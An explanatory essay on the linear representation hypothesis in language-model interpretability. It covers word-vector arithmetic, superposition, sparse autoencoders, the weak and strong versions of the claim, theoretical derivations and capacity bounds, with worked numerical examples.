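# Are concepts in language models stored as directions? The weak and strong linear representation hypotheses, and linearity as a working assumption

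## Concepts as directions, and the weak and strong claims

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "female", "plural" or "written in Arabic" corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of these lists, and the further a list extends along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept. The hypothesis is central to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, because many of the field's tools for reading or editing these lists assume some version of it.

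The name "linear representation hypothesis" is recent. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They credit the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. Some authors derive theorems from the hypothesis and some test it, while the largest group in the survey relies on it to justify a method. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Much of the disagreement within the family is over whether models store some of their concepts as directions or all of them.

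### Word arithmetic

The idea that meaning might have a geometry is older than neural language models. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1973 model by Rumelhart and Abrahamson, which represented concepts as points in a space and relations as steps from one point to another. To complete "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", the model takes the step from rat to pig, applies it from goat, and finds the concept nearest the endpoint.

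Forty years later, *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) showed that the same method worked on word vectors learned by a small neural network. The network was trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. Training gave each word in its vocabulary a vector, a list of between 80 and 1,600 numbers depending on the version. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". Likewise, the difference between "apple" and "apples" nearly matched the difference between "car" and "cars". Nobody had labelled any word as female or plural. On 8,000 grammatical puzzles such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while random guessing would be right far less than 1% of the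 time.

This famous result is somewhat weaker than its reputation suggests. Researchers who run these puzzles normally exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, put them back. On a standard set of analogies, the nearest word was the starting word in 93% of cases ("king" in the royal example) and another word from the question in a further 5%. With those words excluded, a method that did no arithmetic and just returned the nearest neighbour of the starting word got 70% of the plurals right, since a plural usually sits near its singular. The full sum still beat this simpler method in every category, though by widely varying margins, so the steps do carry information. Scores also depend on the puzzles. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, scored 75%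 on one collection and under 30% on a larger one.

### Two directions, with numbers

A case with two numbers per word shows what the hypothesis asserts. Let the direction for royalty be R = (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for femaleness be F = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. Now build "queen" with a royalty of 3 and a femaleness of 2:

queen = 3R + 2F = (2.4, 1.8) + (−1.2, 1.6) = (1.2, 3.4)

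To recover the weights, take the dot product of the word with each direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products:

queen · R = 1.2 × 0.8 + 3.4 × 0.6 = 3

queen · F = 1.2 × (−0.6) + 3.4 × 0.8 = 2

Neither coordinate of "queen", 1.2 or 3.4, means anything by itself, but anyone who knows the two directions can recover both weights exactly. If "king" has weights 3 and −2, "man" 0 and −2, and "woman" 0 and 2, their vectors are (3.6, 0.2), (1.2, −1.6) and (−1.2, 1.6). King minus man plus woman is then (1.2, 3.4), the vector for "queen". With real word vectors, the result is only close to "queen", because real words differ in many ways besides royalty and sex.

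Elhage and colleagues state the general rule. Each feature has a direction W, and when several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the network represents them together as the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A feature here is a property or variable that the model represents. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third without committing to it. The definition used here must leave open how features are stored, because if "feature" meant "thing stored as a direction", all features would be directions by definition.

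"Linear" describes only the step from the features to the vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input". For example, you can't tell whether a speaker is sarcastic from a weighted count of the words in a sentence, and a network may need many layers to work it out. It can then record the result by adding a multiple of one fixed vector. The hypothesis is about how language models represent the results of their computation, so it is compatible with the computation itself being complicated.

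The formula is also ambiguous about how many dimensions a feature can have. On a strict reading, every feature has a single direction of its own. Chris Olah, a co-author, has since preferred a looser reading, in which features only need to combine by addition and strengthen by scaling. This allows a feature to span several dimensions.

### Inside a language model

Word vectors are fixed, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a place to keep money. A modern language model starts with a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) and revises it using the context. Most of these models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. An activation is the list of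 numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, this list has 4,096 entries.

The layers communicate through a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

So at any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, takes this picture from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The picture makes sums of directions look like a natural format for a transformer, but it does not guarantee them, because the architecture does not determine which vectors the layers add.

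Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested sums such as Athens minus Greece plus China on the activations of Llama-2-7b. With raw activations, the word nearest to the result was correct 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first passed each activation through the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words rather than their spellings. The test was easier than Linzen's in one respect, since the candidates were only the words in the task rather than a whole vocabulary. But the improvement still suggests that much of the failure on raw activations comes from other information the activations carry about a word, such as its first letter or whether it is capitalized. Word arithmetic cannot capture some relations, such as opposites. If adding one fixed vector turned every word into its opposite, the same vector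 would lead from "possible" to "impossible" and back again, so it would have to be zero.

Researchers look for directions in activations with standard tools such as linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that learns from labelled examples which direction best predicts a feature. It then predicts the feature from new activations by taking a dot product, as in the worked example. A steering vector is a direction that the experimenter adds to the activations while the model is producing text, to see whether the text changes, say from hostile to friendly. The two methods test different things, because a probe may detect a feature in an activation even if the model doesn't use the feature there.

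Unlike both of these tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalizes it for reconstructing the activation badly and for using too many dictionary entries at once. People then inspect the text on which each entry is active and try to name the entry. One entry that Lee and colleagues cite, from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it steered the model towards writing about the bridge.

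The dictionaries can have far more features than an activation has entries. Anthropic's had 34 million features, while an activation has only a few thousand entries. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. If we add a third direction to the worked example, say (0, 1) for "plural", its dot product with "queen" is 3.4, even though "queen" has no plural component. This false reading is called interference, and it is severe in two dimensions. It can be slight in higher dimensions because, although a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Using nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

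Superposition is useful when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and interfere. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment showed superposition in a toy model. Many researchers think superposition also explains what happens in large language models, but this remains a hypothesis.

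### Some, many, most or all

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) complained that people usually stated the linear representation hypothesis too vaguely to judge, and split it into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that "some or many features used by neural networks are represented as atoms" in the space of activations, where an "atom" is a linear direction. The strong version is that "all (or the vast majority of)" features are represented this way. Smith thought the weak version was "now well supported by considerable empirical evidence", but found the strong version much more speculative and argued that it is probably false.

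Each version contains two quantifiers, and it matters which one a writer has in mind. Lee and colleagues restate the two versions simply as "some" and "all", which are the easy cases logically. One sound counterexample refutes "all features are directions", but no number of successes can prove it, since the next feature may be an exception. "Some features are directions" is proved by a single success, and refuting it would require checking every feature a model uses and finding no direction for any of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weak version is the harder of the two to handle scientifically, because almost nothing could count against it, and they doubt that it should be called a hypothesis.

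People mostly mean that "many" or "the vast majority" of features are linear, and testing either claim requires counting features. Researchers have no agreed way to do this. Smith gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. One can list six features or nine combinations, and a large enough SAE may well do the latter. If the model also held one feature in a nonlinear form, the linear share would be six out of seven on the first list and nine out of ten on the second. The qualification "or the vast majority of" therefore lets the strong claim survive an isolated counterexample, but makes it unclear how many counterexamples would be enough to refute it.

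A counterexample to the strong claim must involve a feature the model actually uses, because the claim covers only features "used by neural networks". Among the four words in the plane, "king" and "woman" have the property "royal or female, but not both", while "queen" and "man" lack it. No direction can pick out this property. Each pair of vectors sums to (2.4, 1.8), so the two pairs have the same total along any direction, and both members of one pair can't score higher than both members of the other. The property is a nonlinear feature only if the model uses it in that form. If the model uses royalty and femaleness instead, the representation is linear and the experimenter has tested for the wrong feature. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". This protects the strong claim from careless counterexamples,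 but it also tempts its defenders to redescribe the features after every failure until they find something linear, which would make the claim as hard to refute as the weak one.

The evidence for the weak claim also needs scrutiny. When some readers doubted that the claim was well supported, Smith explained in a later comment under the essay that the phrase meant that one can often find fairly uncontroversial examples of a network representing something with a direction. Strictly, this shows that at least one such feature exists, and Smith acknowledged that going from there to "some or many" could be seen as a leap. The examples also come from particular models. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers gather evidence. New language models keep replacing the ones people have studied, and what held in one may not hold in the next, so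 Lee and colleagues would tie every claim of linearity to a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

The weak claim is that models represent many of the features they use as directions, and the strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. The weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false. Most of the field's successes with probes, steering and SAEs involve finding directions, so they directly support the weak claim. They support the strong claim only to the extent that the features researchers have looked for, with tools that can find only directions, are representative of the features models use.

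Smith uses "weak" to describe how many features a model stores as directions, but *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses it to describe how cleanly a single feature can be read. The paper calls a yes-or-no feature "weakly linearly represented" when a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three, separates the activations where the feature is present from those where it is absent. Its stricter notion requires one dot product (plus a constant) to return the feature's value, 0 or 1, to within a fixed error on every input. If two features meet the stricter standard, the next MLP can combine them into a "both are present" feature that a flat boundary can pick out. If they are only weakly represented, the margins may be too thin for the MLP to do this. A model could store all its features "weakly" in this second sense,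 which would make the strong claim true on a lenient view of what a direction is.

### Superposition and monosemanticity

People often confuse the linear hypothesis with two other ideas, partly because SAEs use all three. One is superposition. A model can be linear without it, as in the example with two word directions, where two features fit in two dimensions without crowding. In Elhage and colleagues' formal test, the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, and there is superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. For R and F alone, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which is its own inverse. With the "plural" direction added, WᵀW has no inverse. A model could also have superposition even though the strong claim is false, if it stored thousands of features in superposition as directions and a few others in a quite different format.

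A neuron (a single entry of an activation inside an MLP) can respond to several unrelated things without superposition, so such responses alone don't establish it. In the worked example, each of the two numbers mixes royalty with femaleness, even though the plane has room for both. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others showing that training can also produce neurons with mixed meanings when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

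The other idea is monosemanticity, that each feature has one meaning a human can state. Smith points out that this is a separate assumption, and gives the example of a counter in a programming loop. A model that repeats an internal step might store the number of repetitions as a direction, with the strength rising by one each time. This would satisfy the strong claim, but the count would not correspond to anything in the input or output text. Someone who looked up the passages where the direction is active would see no pattern, and would have to understand the whole procedure before the feature made sense. The reverse can also happen. A model might store the hour of the day as a position on a circle, where anyone could say what each point meant although no single direction represented the hour.

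Much of the ambition in interpretability has depended on both the strong claim and monosemanticity, the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can state. If both hold, then, as Smith observes, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and one could hope to make the model safe by checking every entry. If the strong claim is false, the catalogue might omit a feature that matters, and if monosemanticity is false, the feature might be listed without anyone recognising it. SAEs can be useful under much weaker assumptions. Smith thinks the weak claim and some superposition are probably enough.

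## The case that linearity is the general rule

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, is a prominent defender of the strong claim. His argument starts from how a transformer's layers read the residual stream. Other researchers have added mathematical arguments that training produces directions and that an activation can hold a great many of them.

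### How a layer reads a feature

After a rescaling step, every attention head and every MLP begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix of learned weights. In an MLP, this multiplication computes the dot product of the activation with each neuron's weights. The neuron then adds a constant and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero.

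A single neuron can detect "royal and female" in one step from the four word vectors in the worked example. If its weights are R + F = (0.2, 1.4), the weighted sum is the word's royalty plus its femaleness, which is 5 for "queen", 1 for "king", 2 for "woman" and −2 for "man". With a constant of −4, only "queen" has a positive total. Because the stream is a running sum, both features stay in it until some layer cancels them. Until then, any later layer can read them in the same way.

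A code could instead let a value's size change its meaning. Olah gave an example in a November 2024 interview, which appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. In his example, a neuron means one thing when its value is between 1 and 2, and something different between 3 and 4. No single later neuron can pick out the first meaning, because if it is silent at 0 and fires at 1.5, it will fire more strongly at 3.5. The network can solve this with four neurons that switch on at 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. Adding the outputs of the first and last and subtracting those of the middle two gives a constant positive number between 1 and 2, and zero below 0.5 and above 2.5. But this uses an MLP to unpack the value, and only the layers after that MLP can use the result.

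Elhage and colleagues made the general argument in 2022. Olah still holds that models could use nonlinear codes "in principle", but that doing so would be "sort of inefficient". Since this is an argument about efficiency, it better supports the claim that models usually store features as directions than the claim that they always do. Four neurons are few for a model that has thousands in every layer, and a nonlinear code might be worth using if it saved space, or if only one later layer needed the feature. The pressure towards directions should be greatest for features that many parts of the model read. Lee and colleagues regard the idea that networks are biased towards information they can retrieve with little computation as still largely speculative.

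### Addition and scaling

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah explained why he no longer required each feature to have a single direction. Work on features that seem to need several dimensions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, had convinced him that the older definition combined two claims. He kept the one he considered "much deeper", that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and defined this by two conditions. "Composition as addition" means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger feature has a longer vector pointing the same way.

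His reason is that linearity lets researchers interpret the weights. If an activation is the sum a + b, a neuron with weights w receives w · a + w · b. The contribution of a is the same whether or not b is present, and it doubles if a doubles in strength. A researcher can therefore work out from the weights how much each feature excites or inhibits each neuron, even if a is not one-dimensional. Olah wrote that "it's back to the drawing board" if addition and scaling fail, because the effect of a weight on one feature may then depend on whatever else the activation contains.

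Under the new definition, a feature can be a curve or surface, as long as each of its points defines a ray from the origin or another fixed centre. On a ring of weekdays, the angle would give the day, and the distance from the centre would give the strength. Olah compares such a feature to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Someone looking only for Tuesday would still find a direction for it, so Olah thinks the older results with probes and steering vectors support the new definition as well as they supported the old one.

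This makes the strong claim easier to defend, because a ring of weekdays no longer counts against it. The claim still rules out codes that break the scaling condition, such as the one in which 1.5 and 3.5 have unrelated meanings. Olah was less sure whether to add a third condition, that a dot product should recover a feature's strength with little noise. Well-separated one-dimensional features meet this condition automatically, but neighbouring points on a curve may not. If seven days are equally spaced around a circle, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, so the dot product with the Tuesday direction is 62% of its full value when the day is Monday.

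In November 2024, Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "everything I have seen is consistent with this hypothesis". He meant every "natural" network he had seen, since weights written by hand can produce nonlinear representations. He counted multidimensional features as linear, and considered reports of nonlinear features in very small models unresolved. He had spent years looking inside networks, but he did not present his judgement as proof. He accepted that an exception might turn up, and defended working under the hypothesis anyway. He had also written that July that he was "not at all confident" that his definitions would last.

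### From next-word prediction to directions

A separate line of theory starts from next-word prediction, the task language models are trained on. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers called a concept linear for three different reasons. Pairs of words such as king/queen and man/woman might differ in the same direction, a linear probe might measure the concept, or a steering vector might change it without changing anything else. It was not obvious why a concept that passed one of these tests should pass the others.

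Their theory concerns the last step of a model's computation. By then the model has turned the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). It also has a vector γ(y) for every word y that it could produce next, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). The odds between two words therefore depend only on the difference between their vectors:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

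If the steps from "king" to "queen", from "man" to "woman" and from "roi" to "reine" all point the same way, their shared direction is also a linear probe. Its dot product with λ(x) gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one for every pair, up to a positive factor that can differ between pairs.

Steering adds a vector s to λ(x). This changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by s · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which should be positive. The odds of "roi" over "king" should not change, so s must have a dot product of zero with the step from English to French. The same is true for every other concept that can vary independently of sex. If there are enough such concepts, only one direction for s meets all these requirements.

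This steering direction may differ from the probe direction, and we can't use ordinary angles to relate the two, because training constrains only the dot products between context vectors and word vectors. If we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by ten and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by ten, the model makes the same predictions. But two perpendicular differences between word vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are nearly parallel.

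Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with what they call a causal inner product, which makes any two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Under this measure, the probe direction and the steering direction are the same. To estimate the inner product, they assume that knowing the value of one such concept for a random word in the vocabulary tells you almost nothing about the value of another. For example, knowing that a word is French would tell you almost nothing about whether it refers to a woman. This leads them to use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which compensates for any stretching, although their assumptions also allow other choices.

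"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its theory on Llama-2-7b with 27 concepts, including verb endings, translations and male/female. For each word pair, it estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, then compared how well that pair and 100,000 random pairs lined up with it. The pairs lined up for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The direction for French versus Spanish also distinguished Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the male/female direction did not. Before steering, the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding more of the male-to-female vector eventually pushed "king" out of the top five, which became "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

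These are good results for directions, but the sample was favourable because it included only concepts with neat word pairs. The theorems establish that if a concept has parallel word steps, one direction can both measure and steer it, but they don't establish which concepts have such steps. In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch recalled working on what the hypothesis meant after having "quickly abandoned trying to decide whether or not it was true".

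Veitch also worked with Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues on why the steps should be parallel. Their paper, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), describes a simplified language built from yes-or-no concepts. Each word determines the value of every concept, while a context determines only some. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is male or female. The paper derives parallel steps from this model in two ways.

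One derivation uses contexts that leave a concept such as sex open, and assumes that the odds of male to female are the same in all of them. By the log-odds equation, each of these context vectors must then have the same dot product with the step from "king" to "queen" as with the step from "man" to "woman". The two steps are therefore the same within the space that the context vectors span. But "The nurse is a" and "The plumber is a" both leave sex open, and their odds in real text differ. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is stringent.

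Their other derivation uses the contexts that settle the concept, and it relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. If the context makes clear that the next word is female, the probability of "king" should be zero. No finite dot product makes it exactly zero, so training lengthens the step from "king" to "queen" for as long as it runs. The step is in effect a classifier, which has to score female contexts above zero and male contexts below it. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent turns such a classifier towards the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. The step from "man" to "woman" has to separate the same contexts, and there is only one widest-margin direction, so both steps end up pointing the same way. If training also adjusts the context vectors, they line up with the same direction under suitable starting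 conditions.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the steps for any one concept became almost parallel, with average cosines of 0.97 or more (1 would be exactly parallel). This happened even when the dependencies between concepts were random, which suggests that the stringent condition isn't necessary. In Llama-2-7b, the context and word directions for the same concept agreed better than those for different concepts, but far less closely than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to the complexity of real language, and add that abstract concepts may not be one-dimensional. They also concede that their theorem about gradient descent covers only one subproblem of next-word prediction.

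Jiang and colleagues' model has no layers and looks up a vector for each context and each word. Their explanation is therefore independent of Olah's, and having both strengthens the case for linearity. But we can't learn what happens in the middle of a transformer from a model without layers.

### Where the proofs stop

Both theories rely on the dot product between λ(x) and γ(y), which a language model computes only at the end. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate-layer activations. Lee and colleagues object that other researchers nevertheless cite the two papers to justify linear methods throughout the network.

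The gap is a problem because experiments tend to find the clearest linearity in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from records of play. At the fourth of its seven layers, linear probes identified which squares held "my" pieces and which held "yours" with 99% accuracy. In a 28-layer language model, probes and steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Other studies found that steering for sentiment peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end. The nonlinear representations in Lee and colleagues' survey were most often found in the last layer. They list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

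Part of the link between probes and steering holds at any layer. If we add α times a vector v to an activation, the activation's dot product with v rises by α times the squared length of v. This algebra guarantees that the probe's reading will change, but it doesn't determine the effect on the model's output, which depends on all the later nonlinear layers.

The architectural argument applies to the middle layers and may explain the pattern. Halfway through the network, many later layers might need to read a feature. At the last layer, the only remaining step is the multiplication that produces word probabilities, so there is no benefit to making a feature easy to read if it has no bearing on the next word. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, the architectural argument is the better reason to expect linearity in the middle layers, even though it has no proof.

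Some of the geometric evidence is also weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues found that most of their 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, as the causal inner product requires, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7b, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

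The same difficulty affects later work by Park and others on hierarchies of concepts. That work predicted that the step from "animal" to "mammal" would be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and that sibling categories would form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, these findings are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Random categories formed simplices too. In the paper's longer version, even random, untrained word vectors had the same geometry after whitening, a rescaling equivalent to using the causal inner product.

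Two studies from 2026 add to the doubt. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applied the hierarchy test to artificial vectors built only from how often words appear together. The hierarchical geometry can arise there too, so it need not indicate a special mechanism for hierarchies in language models. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* examined mathematical concepts and their more general parents in two reasoning models. The cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child should have been 0, but it was about −0.67. Replacing the parent with an unrelated concept gave −0.70, and perpendicular parent and child vectors of equal length would give −0.71. The vectors for a concept and its parent were therefore nearly as unrelated as those for two concepts chosen at random.

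This doesn't undermine the result that word pairs for the same concept line up. Chance can explain perpendicular directions but not parallel ones, and Park and colleagues compared their pairs with random ones. The evidence that many concepts have directions is therefore stronger than the evidence about how those directions are arranged.

### Is there room for every feature?

A model that stored all its features as directions might need an enormous number of directions. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah observed that an SAE with 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but that the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found, or more than a billion.

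Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a model needs to represent its features linearly. They split the linear hypothesis into two claims. Linear storage means that the activation is a weighted sum of storage vectors, one for each feature, as in Elhage and colleagues' account. Linear readout means that each feature also has a readout vector, whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength to within a fixed error.

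A feature's storage vector and readout vector can differ. Suppose the storage vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happiness of 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The readout vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover the 2 and the 3 exactly, although the storage vectors are only 45 degrees apart. Each readout vector needs to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' storage vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that all the storage vectors can even point in almost the same direction if the vectors are long enough. This is another reason not to treat perpendicular concept vectors as the mark of a linear representation.

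Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are present at once. If the features are stored linearly but can be decoded by any method, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, by a classical result from compressed sensing. If the features must also be read out linearly, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed when any decoding is allowed, and roughly quadruples it when the readout must be linear.

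The k² comes from interference. If the overlap between any two directions is at most μ, then k features can together distort a reading by up to kμ. To keep the error below ε, the overlap must be below ε/k. Garg and colleagues' proof draws the directions at random, and the draw succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of dimensions is

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ)

Suppose there are a billion yes-or-no features, with ten present at a time. If ε is 0.5, just enough to tell 0 from 1, and δ is 1%, then μ is 0.05 and d is 800 × (41.4 + 4.6), or about 36,800 dimensions. A trillion features would need about 47,900 dimensions, only 30% more. But a billion features with twenty present at a time would need about 147,400.

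So the total number of features isn't a problem for the strong claim, but the number present at once might be. Llama-2-7b has 4,096 dimensions, for which the formula guarantees correct readings of a billion features only if no more than three are present at once, and an ordinary sentence surely involves more than three.

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference pushes a reading the same way, but usually much of it cancels. With random directions, the typical error is about the square root of k/d, or 0.16 for a hundred features in 4,096 dimensions. An absent feature would then give a reading above 0.5 about 0.07% of the time, which amounts to nearly 700,000 false readings among a billion features. Trained networks may do better than random directions. Olah pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that some features are much less likely than others to occur together,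 which a network can use to fit them in.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and a ReLU to the readout barely changes the limit, so it also applies to a neuron in the next layer. This complicates the architectural argument, because linear readout saves later layers work but needs more dimensions. A model short of dimensions could fit in more simultaneous features by decoding them nonlinearly, and it might still store them as directions. Those features would meet Olah's conditions of addition and scaling but fail his possible third one. A linear probe could miss them, so a failed probe is not enough to show that a feature is stored nonlinearly.

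Reading features is also limited, because a layer with d₂ neurons has only d₂ readouts. It cannot pick out a billion features one by one, even if each one is accessible. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer does more than extract individual features.

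## The case that only the weak claim holds

Directions may let a model store many concepts and use them with little computation without being the only format it uses. Lewis Smith wrote *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* while working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, though the views in it are Smith's own. Smith accepted the weak claim but questioned the idea of a complete catalogue of meaningful directions. Smith suspected that few researchers would defend this idea if someone spelled it out, although many of their plans depended on it.

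### What a search for directions can find

Smith warned against treating the features that researchers have found as typical of everything in a model, since probes, steering vectors and SAEs are all methods for finding directions. An SAE can only produce a sum of directions, so it can't show that an activation has some other format. Good reconstructions don't prove that the model stores features as directions either. Smith cites Leo Gao's observation, from a paper with OpenAI, that a large enough SAE could give every activation in its training data its own dictionary entry. The SAE would then reconstruct those activations perfectly, whatever format the model used.

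Smith's example of coloured shapes shows a milder version of the problem. Suppose a model represents red, blue and green circles, triangles and squares by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. It needs six directions in all. If r is the direction for red and c the direction for circle, then

red circle = r + c

An SAE with six entries could learn these directions and use two of them for each object. An SAE with nine entries could instead learn one for each combination and use one at a time. Both would reconstruct every activation exactly, but training penalizes an SAE for the number of entries it uses or for their total strength, and the nine combinations incur a smaller penalty under either measure. If r and c are perpendicular and have length one, the two separate entries have a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2, while one combined entry of length one needs a strength of only √2, or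 about 1.41. Training therefore favors the combinations over the model's own variables when the SAE has enough entries to represent them.

The difference matters for new inputs. If the training data contained no green squares, the six directions would still describe one, as green plus square. The dictionary of combinations would have only eight entries. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, and no sum of those entries with positive strengths gives a green square. A list of combinations also grows much faster than a list of directions. Ten attributes with three values each need 30 directions but have 59,049 combinations. Smith compares such a list to the number system of Funes, a Borges character who gives each number its own name and can't see why this defeats the purpose of a number system. We may therefore learn no more about the model from a larger SAE.

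In the discussion below the essay, Smith reasoned that if the strong claim is true, a model has a definite set of linear features, and a large, well-tuned SAE should converge on them. The SAE's performance might also change visibly once it is large enough to find them all. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. But the coloured shapes suggest that an SAE might fail to converge even on a perfectly linear model, so the lack of evidence counts more against SAEs than against linear storage.

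The argument about search methods weakens the support that past successes give the strong claim, but it gives no examples of nonlinear features. Those successes should still count as some support, because linear methods can fail. In the worked example, no linear probe can separate "king" and "woman" from "queen" and "man", so a linear probe that works on fresh data has passed a real test. One commenter had helped test steering vectors on a large set of concepts and found that many did not steer well. The commenter considered this weak evidence against the strong claim but admitted that the inference was not rigorous. Steering can also fail because the experimenter chose a poor direction or the wrong layer.

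### Rules that a system follows without storing them

Smith's more positive argument responds to Olah, who had inferred from a model's knowledge of small San Francisco coffee shops that it must have many undiscovered features. Smith objected that this follows only if a model must have a direction for everything it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had attacked a similar assumption about minds, that there is "no computation without representation", in his early 1980s essay *Styles of Mental Representation*.

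Dennett distinguished three ways in which a system can hold information. Under the definition quoted in *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000), information is explicit if a physical object in a relevant place in the system, such as a formula or a string, has an interpretation and the system has a mechanism for reading it. A direction in the residual stream meets this definition, since later layers can read it with a dot product. Information is implicit if it follows logically from explicit information. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) gives the example of a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" and so implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

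The remaining way is tacit. Dennett's example was a pocket calculator, which displays 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule, because engineers designed its circuits to behave as arithmetic requires. A calculator that used a stored table of sums could give the same answers, but its knowledge would be explicit. Chandler notes that Dennett conceded he had given only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition" of "tacit".

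Smith applied the idea to chess. A network might store the rule for how a knight moves and use it, or it might have a collection of circuits that find knight moves without the rule being stored anywhere. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They identified 22 of its 360 attention heads that attend mainly to squares a knight's move away, along with 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

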